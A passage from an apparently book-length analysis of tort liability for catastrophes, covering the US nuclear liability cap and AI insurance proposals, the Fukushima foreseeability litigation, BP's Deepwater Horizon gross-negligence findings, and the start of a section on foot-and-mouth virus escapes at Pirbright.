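Critics consider the cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay the full expected cost of accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where the law does not cap the operator's liability. That disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. If three reactors at one American site released radiation in the same way, liability would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid for the rest of the damage.

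Economists disagree widely about what the cap is worth. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules passed in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate in 2008 was about $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

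The estimates depend heavily on assumptions about the worst accidents. If an accident does $100 billion of damage, the American fund leaves about $84 billion of it uncovered. The expected annual cost to the public of that uncovered damage is $84,000 per reactor if the chance of such an accident is 1 in 1 million a year, and $8.4 million if it is 1 in 10,000. There have been too few meltdowns to choose confidently between those probabilities.

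The Act's supporters reply that ordinary liability would not have made owners pay the full cost either. A company with $10 billion and no special insurance could pay its victims at most $10 billion, and only after years in court, whereas the fund provides $16.3 billion. This is a good argument against simply repealing the Act, but it is less convincing against keeping the fund and also charging owners for the risk above the cap, which Congress could do.

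The subsidy is clearest for small reactors. Those below 100 megawatts pay nothing into the pool and need at most $74 million of insurance. The government covers any further damage up to $560 million, the limit that the Supreme Court considered in 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists several planned designs below that threshold, including an 80-megawatt design in Texas.

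### A model for AI

Some researchers propose adapting the nuclear scheme for AI. Cristian Trout makes the fullest case in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He proposes making frontier developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developers would be liable, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study how such accidents could happen, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, as he thinks nuclear insurers have done. He does not regard insurance as a substitute for regulation.

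Some losses would still be too large for any insurer. In another 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government cover these and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. (Weil would rely on punitive damages instead.) Such a fee could solve the problem of the $60 million precaution, because the company would avoid a $1 billion fee by taking it. Even if the experts underestimated the probability tenfold, the fee would be $100 million and the precaution would still be worth buying. The fee would work even if the government could not pay a trillion dollars, because the company pays it before any accident.

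The comparison with nuclear power has weaknesses. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity need. Inspectors can measure radiation at a reactor's fence, but if a criminal attacks a hospital using one company's model, modified by another, the insurers may argue for years about whether the policy applies.

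A pool would also be harder for AI developers to build. Raising $15.8 billion takes $165.9 million from each of 95 reactors, but it would take $3.2 billion from each of five AI developers. American electricity companies mostly served separate regions in 1979, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and would have much more to lose by letting rivals inspect their work.

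The original reason for the nuclear cap also does not apply to AI. Congress capped liability in 1957 because it wanted reactors that companies refused to build without a cap, whereas AI developers have built their models without one. A legislature that offered AI developers a cap should therefore ask for more in return than Congress asked of the nuclear industry, such as strict liability for every covered accident and a fee for the risk above the limit.

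## Fukushima: was the tsunami foreseeable?

When a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station on 11 March 2011, its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), became strictly liable to the victims, without the kind of cap that American law sets. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno describes the scheme in the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021(Ju)342* (2022). An operator must arrange insurance or a deposit of 120 billion yen for each site, and the state can help it pay if the damage exceeds that amount. By 2022 the state had given TEPCO about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance.

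Victims can therefore win against TEPCO without proving fault. As recently as September 2026, a court in Osaka ordered the company to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). Fault did matter when evacuees sued the state for failing to regulate TEPCO, when shareholders sued the company's former directors, and when three of those directors stood trial for professional negligence. The judges in these cases had to consider whether anyone should have acted on a disputed scientific warning, and whether acting on it would have prevented the accident.

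### Nine years of warning

Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, more than twice the height of the tsunami their designers had planned for. In July 2002 the government's Earthquake Research Committee published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the north-eastern coast. Three large "tsunami earthquakes", which shake the ground fairly gently but raise high waves, had struck parts of this zone since 1600. The committee concluded that another could strike anywhere in the zone, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole zone and, according to Yuichi Kaido in *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit*, 6 per cent for the stretch off Fukushima. Kaido represented the shareholders, so his account is partisan.

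Some other experts disagreed with the committee because they linked such earthquakes to particular seabed structures or thought the northern and southern parts of the zone behaved differently. A few months before the committee's assessment, a panel of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose members included TEPCO researchers, had published a method for calculating tsunami heights that assumed no source off Fukushima. In March 2003 the committee itself graded the reliability of its assessment C, meaning "slightly low", because it had so little data.

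In September 2006 regulators told nuclear companies to check their plants against tsunamis that were extremely rare but might occur during a plant's lifetime. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to apply the 2002 assessment to Fukushima. Around April 2008 the affiliate reported that a tsunami could reach 15.707 metres at the south-east of the site and leave about 2.6 metres of water beside Unit 4. On the east side, which also faced the sea, the water would stay below the level of the site.

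According to Kaido, TEPCO's civil engineers proposed protective measures in June and July 2008. Sakae Muto, a senior executive, rejected the proposal and had the Society of Civil Engineers study the 2002 assessment further. People elsewhere in the nuclear industry asked whether such a delay was acceptable. At a meeting in February 2009, TEPCO's president and chairman heard that a large tsunami was possible, but the company still built no protective works.

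The earthquake of March 2011 was the largest ever recorded in Japan and released over 20 times as much energy as the one the committee had described. Water poured onto the site from the east as well as the south-east, stood up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings and disabled the emergency power supply. Without power to cool them, the cores of Units 1 to 3 overheated and melted. Fortune reports that 154,000 people had to leave their homes. By 2022, there had been no reports of residents dying from radiation, but some had died during the evacuation.

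### What TEPCO could have done

The claimants and courts considered four main precautions:

- A seawall. Studying the problem would have taken several years and construction several more, so a wall begun in 2008 would probably not have been ready.
- Watertight buildings and equipment rooms. The Tokyo District Court thought TEPCO could have finished these before March 2011.
- A backup power source on higher ground, which shareholders said would have kept the cooling systems running.
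- Shutting down the reactors until other protection was in place.

Kaido names three other Japanese nuclear sites, including the Hamaoka and Tokai Daini power stations, that had made rooms watertight before the accident. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) adds that TEPCO had already sealed some rooms at Fukushima Daiichi itself.

Kaido gives no prices for these measures, but the Hand test can be used to estimate how much would have been worth spending. The court that later ruled against the executives put TEPCO's loss at 13.3 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. A 6 per cent chance of that loss over 30 years is an expected loss of about 800 billion yen, or $5.8 billion. This assumes that the assessment was right and that any such earthquake would have been as disastrous as the real one. If each assumption had only a one in ten chance of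 being true, the figure would fall to 8 billion yen, or $58 million. Watertight doors might well have cost less than that, but a long shutdown would certainly have cost more.

### Four answers from the courts

| Case | Was the warning reliable enough to require action? | Would precautions have prevented the accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuees against the state, Supreme Court, June 2022 | Not decided | Probably not, because the wave would have overwhelmed a seawall |
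| Shareholders against executives, Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Yes | Yes, by making buildings and rooms watertight |
| Shareholders against executives, Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | No | The executives won on foreseeability |
| Criminal trial of executives, 2019 to 2025 | No, at least not to require a shutdown | The trial court considered only a shutdown |

**The state.** In 2020 the Sendai High Court found the state liable. It concluded that by the end of 2002 the industry minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site, and that he should have ordered protection by the end of 2006. Because the evacuees had described precautions in reasonable detail, the court presumed that these would have worked unless the state showed otherwise, which it had not.

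The Supreme Court reversed this in June 2022, with one of the four judges dissenting. A regulator's inaction is unlawful in Japan only if it is "extremely unreasonable", which is much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care. But the majority decided the case on causation. They reasoned that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 assessment, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed for the tsunami it had estimated in 2008. That wall would mainly have protected the south-east side. The real tsunami was much larger and also came from the east, so it would probably have flooded the site anyway.

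This argument holds only if TEPCO would have built a wall and nothing else. Kanno, who agreed with the majority, wrote that no expert before 2011 seemed to have seriously argued for other protection as well, or to have known that watertight rooms would be reliable. He compared the case to a rail accident that might have been avoided with safety equipment other railways had not yet installed. Learned Hand had rejected much the same defence from tug owners, who argued that hardly anyone else supplied radios. The two judges' views might be consistent if watertight doors were unproven in 2011, since everyone knew that radios worked, but several nuclear sites had already installed such doors.

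Justice Koichi Kusano considered whether the state should be liable for the accident that the predicted tsunami would have caused, but concluded that there would probably have been none, because the smaller earthquake would have left the outside power lines intact. The precautions, which would have failed against the real tsunami, would therefore probably not have been needed for the predicted one either. Kusano said he was "filled with horror" at how much avoiding an accident would have depended on luck. Unit 4's fuel happened to be out of its reactor that day, and Unit 3 happened to be drawing power through Unit 2. He thought relying on such luck could be strong evidence that the state had breached its duty, even though it had not caused the accident.

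Justice Mamoru Miura, dissenting, would have held the state liable. He wrote that safety law required operators to prepare even for extremely rare tsunamis, so regulators had to err on the side of safety when the science was uncertain rather than wait for an established view. In his opinion, the C grade reflected a shortage of data and did not make the assessment unreasonable. Kaido reports that Miura also thought the precautions should have included watertight rooms.

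An awkward consequence of the majority's approach is that a defendant who ignored a warning can escape liability if the disaster is much worse than predicted, because the precautions the warning called for would have been too weak. Lower courts have nonetheless followed the approach. In *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024), the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable. That judgment and seven others in similar suits became final in January 2026, according to *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (2026), a list from Japan's science ministry (MEXT).

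In 2012, forty-eight shareholders sued five former TEPCO executives on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to TEPCO rather than to the shareholders. On 13 July 2022, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five to pay 13.321 trillion yen. *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that this included about 1.6 trillion yen for decommissioning and 4.6 trillion yen for decontamination and related work. The rest was compensation TEPCO owed victims.

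Judge Yoshihide Asakura did not require the science to be settled. The 2002 assessment came from an official body, he held, and many of the country's leading earthquake researchers had discussed it in three stages, so executives could not treat it like one researcher's paper. He also relied on a study that reconstructed the tsunami of the year 869 from the sediment it left behind. (The Tokyo High Court took the opposite view in its 2024 case against the state, where it held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site from what was known about the earthquake of 869.)

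Asakura accepted that asking the civil engineers for more research was defensible, though he suspected that Muto wanted to delay the expense. He found the executives at fault because they left the plant unprotected while they waited. They could have made the buildings and important rooms watertight, and he thought this would have prevented the disaster. The previous October he had become the first judge in any Fukushima case to visit the plant, and one of the shareholders' lawyers thought the visit might explain his strong language.

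Four retired executives could not pay $97 billion. Fortune, citing the Kyodo news agency, reported that they would pay as much as their assets allowed. The judgment-proof problem therefore applies to directors even more than to companies, and an award a thousand times smaller might have frightened them just as much. But personal liability can still help deter executives. TEPCO survived the accident with state support, so its executives had less reason to fear the company's liability than their own.

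The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) quotes the court's finding that the defendants "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, Presiding Judge Toshikazu Kino thought the 2002 assessment was too weak a basis for requiring protection against so large a tsunami. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, but there were no reports of a decision by early December 2026.

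In the criminal trial, the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of the same executives in 2019. According to Kaido, the court held that the assessment was not reliable enough to require TEPCO to halt its reactors, and did not rule on lesser precautions. The High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023, which Reuters described as at odds with the shareholders' victory. The Supreme Court made two of them final on 5 March 2025. The third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October. The criminal law scholar Masahide Maeda wrote in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025) that earlier case law had made this outcome predictable.

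The acquittals and the 2022 award conflict less than they appear to. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil award, and the two trial courts considered different precautions. Under the reasoning in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, doubtful science may justify fitting watertight doors even if it does not justify shutting down a power station. The High Court's 2025 ruling is harder to reconcile with the award, because both courts decided the same civil claim.

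### Judging a flood after it has happened

The executives' best argument is that people are judging their decisions already knowing what happened. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that someone who caused an accident must have been careless.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect by playing recordings of about 30 minutes, with slides, to 76 Stanford undergraduates. The recordings described a city that had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator $100,000 each winter to raise it if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the Hand test the operator was worth hiring only if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

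One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The others heard almost identical evidence at a trial, after the city had chosen not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery, and decided whether the city was liable. The judge also warned some of them about hindsight and told them to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

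| Group | Found the precaution necessary |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Knowing about the flood more than doubled the share who thought the city should have hired the operator, and the judge's warning made almost no difference. The experiment was small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. It also compared a hearing with a trial, where people may be readier to blame someone. The mock jurors did not deliberate and were not told that the bakery had to prove its case. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggested that people might instead underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, and the experiment could not show which group had estimated the risk correctly. However, the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of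 the previous 60 years and had never risen as high as the bridge, which suggests that the group not told about the flood was closer.

Later research mostly supports them on negligence. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants. When an action had caused harm, people thought the harm had been more probable and were more likely to call the action negligent. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports a similar bias among professional judges in a criminal case, although earlier evidence on judges was sparse and inconsistent. The original 1975 experiment on hindsight, by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, has a weaker replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants in 2021, and two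 failures, in 2024 and 2025.

None of this proves that hindsight decided the Fukushima cases, most of which the defendants won, though it might have affected them. TEPCO's estimate of 15.7 metres is close to the real tsunami's height of about 15 metres largely by coincidence, but the match makes the estimate sound like an exact prediction. The estimate was for one part of the site and assumed a far smaller earthquake, and it implied less than half the actual depth of water around the buildings.

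### How settled must the science be?

The opposite danger is that a court demands more certainty than anyone can have about a rare event. Hiroyuki Kawai, another of the shareholders' lawyers, pointed out that nobody has ever accurately predicted a major earthquake, MarketBeat reported. He argued that if foreseeability required accurate prediction, nobody could ever be liable for failing to prepare for one. In negligence law, normally only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, and a tsunami flooding a coastal power station is the same kind of harm whether it leaves 2.6 metres of water or 5.5. The tsunami's size matters more to whether a particular precaution would have worked.

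A court could treat doubts about the science as part of the probability. Miura cited an international safety target under which an existing reactor should suffer severe core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. A 6 per cent chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year, 20 times the target. Let c be the chance that the assessment was right, and q the chance that such a tsunami would badly damage a core. If the risk is negligible when the assessment is wrong, the annual risk exceeds the target when

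c × q × 1/500 > 1/10,000, which is the same as c × q > 1/20.

If the tsunami was certain to damage a core, the assessment needed only a 5 per cent chance of being right. A panel of leading seismologists surely deserved that much confidence, even with a C for reliability. But if Kusano was right that the predicted tsunami would probably have left the cores intact, the chance of core damage, q, might be only 1 in 10, and the assessment would need a 50 per cent chance of being right. TEPCO could have estimated q without settling the dispute among seismologists. It needed to find out what 2.6 metres of water would do to its power supply, and it could have studied that while the civil engineers studied the earthquakes.

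Courts can also limit hindsight bias by relying on what people wrote and said before the accident. TEPCO's engineers recommended protection in 2008, before the disaster could influence them, so their recommendation is much better evidence of what reasonable care required than an expert's opinion in 2022. But relying on written warnings would have left the shareholders with a weaker case against an operator that had never estimated the tsunami. TEPCO commissioned its estimate only after regulators ordered a safety review, and the regulators did not then require it to build anything.

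## Deepwater Horizon: gross negligence and a solvent defendant

The Japanese judges disagreed about whether anyone should have foreseen the tsunami. There was no such dispute about the Deepwater Horizon, because every oil company knows that a well can blow out. On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, and exploded on the drilling rig above it. Eleven men died. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico until engineers capped the well on 15 July.

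BP held the lease and made the main decisions about the well. Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. Most of the federal lawsuits went to one judge, Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in New Orleans. He heard this maritime case without a jury, so he had to give reasons for his decision. His *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial* (2014) explains in 153 pages what each company should have done.

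### How the cement failed

By 9 April BP was $60 million over budget and 54 days behind schedule, and each extra day cost it about $1 million. Drilling mud must be heavy enough to hold back oil and gas but light enough not to fracture the rock, and the rock was so fragile that BP had almost no margin left between the two. BP drilled another 100 feet anyway, a decision that Barbier considered dangerous and motivated by profit.

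The damaged hole filled with debris, and the steel casing buckled when the crew lowered it in. Before pumping cement, they had to convert a valve near the bottom so that fluid could flow only downwards. This should have taken 500 to 700 pounds per square inch (psi). On the ninth attempt the pressure reached 3,142 psi and something gave way. "We blew it at 3,142, but still not sure what we blew yet," a BP engineer said. Barbier concluded that the casing had split and that the cement escaped through the split and never sealed off the oil and gas below it.

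BP could have found this out by running a cement bond log, which uses sound to check where cement has settled. BP's own best practices called for one, and contractors were on the rig ready to run it, but BP sent them home on the morning of 20 April. Its plan for the well required a log only if fluid went missing during the cement job, and none had. Barbier held that a prudent operator who knew about the trouble with the valve would have run the log anyway.

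The Hand test supports him. A BP manager estimated that the log would cost about $530,000 and take 10 to 12 hours, so the total, including the delay to the rig, would have been roughly $1 million. The disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion. Against a loss of that size, the log was worth running if it reduced the chance of a blowout by more than 1 in 65,000. According to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a report by Congress's auditors, the industry has drilled about 55,000 wells in American federal waters since the 1940s. Only Macondo has caused a spill on this scale, so at an average well the log might barely have been worth its cost. It was clearly worth its cost at Macondo, where the rock was fragile, a valve had failed eight times and the casing may have been broken.

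### The misread pressure test

With the log skipped, the only check left on the cement was a negative pressure test. The crew were about to replace much of the heavy mud with seawater so that the rig could leave, and the cement would then have to hold back the oil and gas. The test simulates those conditions by temporarily lowering the pressure in the well. If the well is sealed, the gauges stay at zero. The experts agreed that an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

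The gauge on the drill pipe showed 1,400 psi. A second pipe, the kill line, showed no pressure, and nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes. BP's supervisors on the rig and the Transocean crew relied on the kill line and passed the test. They attributed the 1,400 psi reading to a "bladder effect", but no witness at the trial had ever heard of that as a reason to pass. When one supervisor later emailed an explanation of the effect, a BP vice-president replied with more than 500 question marks. The kill line was most likely clogged with leftover sealing material, which BP had pumped into the well to save the cost of disposing of it ashore.

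At 8:52 pm one of the supervisors, Don Vidrine, phoned Mark Hafle, a senior engineer in Houston. Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on one pipe and none on the other. The call ended at 9:02. For another 36 minutes the oil and gas were still below the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that can close a well. Starting a new test in that time would have averted the disaster. At 9:14 Vidrine ordered the crew to carry on replacing the mud. Hafle did nothing more, though he could have checked the live data on his computer. The first explosion came at 9:49.

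BP's internal investigators knew about this call but left it out of their report, which said they had found no evidence that the supervisors consulted anyone outside their team about the pressure. Barbier called that statement "patently false" and inferred that the investigators had wanted to spare BP further blame.

Judge Barbier was careful about hindsight. Investigators could study at leisure the pressure data that the crew had seen scrolling across a screen, so he excused the crew for missing a rise of 100 psi just after nine o'clock. He did not excuse them for missing a rise of 246 psi a few minutes later, when the pumps were off. His findings against Vidrine and Hafle depended even less on hindsight, because one had told the other about the problem before the explosion.

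### From separate errors to gross negligence

The government argued that an extreme departure from reasonable care was enough for gross negligence. BP argued that the person must also have known of the risk and gone ahead regardless, which is closer to recklessness. Barbier preferred the government's definition, partly because Congress had listed gross negligence and wilful misconduct separately. He also found that Vidrine and Hafle had been reckless, so BP would have lost under its own definition too.

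Barbier reached this conclusion in two ways, the first of which relied on the pressure test alone. Reasonable care requires more as the danger grows, and he cited an example from an 1822 case: leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street is ordinary neglect, but leaving a bag of jewels there is gross negligence. Macondo was a deep, high-pressure well with a history of trouble. A simple pass-or-fail test left little room for an honest mistake, and repeating it would have been an "extremely light burden" compared with the foreseeable harm. In Hand test terms, negligence becomes gross when B is a tiny fraction of P × L.

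Barbier's second route to gross negligence was cumulative. He listed eight negligent acts, including drilling the last 100 feet, skipping the log, using the leftover material and misreading the test, and held that together they amounted to gross negligence even if each was only ordinary negligence. This can be reconciled with the rule that courts should assess precautions one at a time, because the precautions at Macondo depended on one another. Each shortcut made a bad cement job more likely or harder to detect, which made the remaining checks more valuable. By the evening of 20 April, an accurate pressure test was worth far more than it would have been at a well where everything else had been done properly.

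### Dividing the blame

| Company | Share of fault | Degree of fault | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 67% | Reckless | The eight acts above |
| Transocean | 30% | Negligent | Misreading the test, closing the well too late, poor maintenance of the blowout preventer |
| Halliburton | 3% | Negligent | Missing the pressure rise shortly after 9:08 pm |

Transocean's share was smaller mainly because BP had created the emergency and had days to consider its choices, while the crew had minutes. Halliburton's share looks surprisingly small, given that it had recommended an unstable cement and had not passed on all its test results. Barbier called its conduct over the cement "egregious", including the destruction of computer simulations after the accident. But Halliburton bore no share of fault for this conduct because it had not caused the blowout. The cement was put in the wrong place,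 where even perfect cement would have failed.

Barbier also thought BP deserved punitive damages, but he could not award them. In the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Louisiana, a company does not pay punitive damages in maritime cases for recklessness by operational staff unless the recklessness came from company policy or a policy-making official approved it. Barbier plainly disliked this rule, observing that the oil and gas would presumably have behaved the same way if an executive had misread the test. He added that BP would have been liable for punitive damages under the rules in two other regions.

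### What the finding was worth

The finding of gross negligence mattered most for the penalty under the Clean Water Act, which depends on the number of barrels spilled. The maximum was $1,100 a barrel for ordinary negligence and $4,300 for gross negligence. The government said that 4.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf, and BP said 2.45 million. Barbier put the figure at 3.19 million in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015), while acknowledging that nobody could know precisely. At 3.19 million barrels, the finding raised the maximum penalty from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP agreed to pay $5.5 billion, about $2 billion more than a court could have imposed without the finding.

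The finding could also have lifted a cap on damages. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the holder of an offshore lease strictly liable for a spill. At the time of the spill, it capped damages at $75 million, plus the full cost of cleanup. The cap does not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety regulation caused the spill. BP had already waived the cap, so the finding made little difference to BP. But Barbier also ruled that breaching a regulation on cementing, which required BP to prevent leaks through the well, could lift the cap. He had earlier rejected that argument because such a regulation came close to a ban on oil spills, so the cap would protect hardly anyone. Congress has not abolished the cap, and adjustments for inflation had raised it to about $168 million by 2023.

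In October 2015 BP settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for $20.8 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* gives the parts:

- $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, and up to $700 million more for damage discovered later
- $5.5 billion for the Clean Water Act penalty, of which 80 per cent goes to restoring the Gulf
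- $4.9 billion to the five states and up to $1 billion to local governments for economic losses
- $600 million for other claims, including the cost of assessing the damage

BP had also agreed to pay $4 billion when it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2013. In January 2018 it put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion before tax, including the clean-up and compensation to businesses and individuals. ECO Magazine reported that the settlement would take about 16 years to pay. BP is still paying, and its finance chief put the 2025 payments at $1.2 billion, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

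This was only partly due to negligence law, because BP owed much of the compensation under the Oil Pollution Act no matter how careful it had been. The Act also covers lost profits, such as those of a hotel with empty rooms, that maritime negligence law would mostly have excluded as pure economic loss.

### An unusually easy case

Barbier had several advantages that a judge might not have after another catastrophe. Transocean's data sank with the rig, but Halliburton's system had been sending readings ashore, and he also had emails and interview notes. Engineers already had a standard for the pressure test, and even BP's experts agreed that the test had failed. Nobody needed to estimate a remote probability. Money could compensate for most of the loss, though not for the eleven deaths, and BP was rich enough to pay. A company with a tenth of its assets would have gone bankrupt and left most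 of the bill to others.

The claimants also argued that BP, which took 87 days to stop the oil, should have planned better for a deepwater blowout. Barbier held that BP's planning was not grossly negligent, largely because the plan met federal regulations and matched industry practice. He cited *The T. J. Hooper* and accepted that a whole industry can lag behind, but he still counted compliance in BP's favour. He did not decide whether the plan was negligent, because ordinary negligence would not have changed the result. The finding of gross negligence therefore punished BP for drilling the well below the industry's standards, but no company paid extra for the whole industry's poor preparation for a deepwater blowout.

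### Does liability make drilling safer?

In Claims Journal's *BP Oil Spill Settlement Finalized, Rises to More Than $20B* (2015), a US official said the settlement would let other companies know they would be responsible for such harm. BP had already received such a warning after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured about 180 in March 2005. It paid a $50 million criminal fine and set aside at least $1.6 billion for compensation. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had concentrated on preventing personal injuries, such as those from falls, and neglected process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and major leaks.

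BP did respond. Barbier found that it had a process safety system that covered Macondo, and that the evidence did not show the system was defective. But the system did not stop staff from cutting corners to save a few hours. Perhaps $1.6 billion, only about a month's profit at the time, was too little to change the company. A threat to the company's finances may also have little effect on a supervisor who is behind schedule and thinks the well is probably fine. One BP engineer wrote of another shortcut, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". But two disasters at one company cannot show that liability fails to deter, because nobody knows how many accidents it prevented.

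Better evidence comes from onshore drilling. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers reduced their output, and their environmental records improved substantially. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better records. Liability seems to deter companies that cannot avoid paying. However, the study measured fairly common pollution, and the result may not apply to disasters that most managers never expect to see.

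The evidence is thinner for offshore drilling. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that safety in the Gulf had improved since 2010, but unevenly across companies. New regulations, new equipment and fear of liability all arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which helped. The absence of another Macondo proves almost nothing, because if one well in 55,000 causes such a disaster, the chance of drilling 5,000 wells without one is about 91 per cent.

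BP now ties part of its executives' pay to process safety. It reports that the number of serious process safety incidents across the group made up 15 per cent of its 2025 bonus scorecard, and financial results made up 55 per cent. Deaths at work that year reduced the overall score only from 1.63 to 1.59 out of 2.

### The rules since 2010

Regulators supplemented liability with new rules. Within six months of the blowout, the Department of the Interior had tightened its rules on cementing and blowout preventers and required offshore operators to have a safety management system. These systems resemble British safety cases, but a regulator does not have to accept one before the operator starts work. The department also broke up the agency that had both promoted offshore drilling and policed its safety, much as Britain had separated those jobs after Piper Alpha.

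In 2016 the Interior Department adopted a broader rule on well control. It included a standard margin between the weight of the drilling mud and the pressure that would fracture the rock, the margin BP had used up at Macondo. The first Trump administration relaxed parts of the rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in 2023.

The second Trump administration undid part of the reorganisation in July 2026, when it merged the bureau that leases offshore areas with the one that enforces safety. Democrats and environmentalists said this reversed key reforms made after the disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In August the merged agency proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the administration's second attempt to relax them (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).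 The Interior Department promised to maintain "strong safety and environmental oversight" (Oil and Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*).

These changes also matter for liability, because Barbier treated compliance with regulations as evidence against gross negligence. In November 2026 GAO called on the department to do more to ensure the industry is prepared for a spill. Until it does, an operator with a poor spill plan may be able to defend itself as BP did, by showing the plan met the regulations.

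## Virus escapes from the Pirbright laboratory

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, an Act of Congress allowed a hotel with empty rooms to claim its lost profits. British businesses had no such statute when foot-and-mouth disease twice broke out near Pirbright in Surrey, where scientists were studying the virus. Businesses sued after each outbreak, and each time a judge held that nobody at the site owed them a duty to prevent their losses.

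Foot-and-mouth disease very rarely infects people, but it spreads fast among cattle, pigs and sheep, and countries without it restrict imports from countries that have it. Governments therefore kill infected herds and stop farmers from moving healthy ones. One escape can lead to the deaths of a few thousand animals and cause farmers hundreds of miles away to lose money.

### The auctioneers

In late 1959 or early 1960, cattle near Pirbright caught foot-and-mouth disease, and the Ministry of Agriculture closed the markets at Guildford and Farnham. Weller & Co, who auctioned cattle at both, sued the research institute for their lost profits. The Dairy Site's *FMD outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent* (2007) explains that the institute had imported a virus from Africa for its experiments. Nobody had proved that this virus caused the outbreak, but in 1965 Mr Justice Widgery decided,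 as a preliminary issue, whether the auctioneers could win if it had.

Widgery held that the auctioneers could not recover their loss. The institute had a duty of care because an escaped virus might infect cattle in the neighbourhood, so it owed that duty to the owners of cattle, and the auctioneers owned none. Their loss was easy to foresee, but it was pure economic loss. In a passage reproduced in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, Widgery pointed out that an escape could foreseeably harm "almost all businesses in that area", including hauliers, dairymen and sellers of cattle feed. If foreseeability were enough, the institute might have to pay all of them.

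The auctioneers also relied on *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case that makes an occupier of land strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, for the escape of certain dangerous things. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965), that rule covers only proximate and direct consequences, so the auctioneers could not recover under it either.

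### Cracked drains

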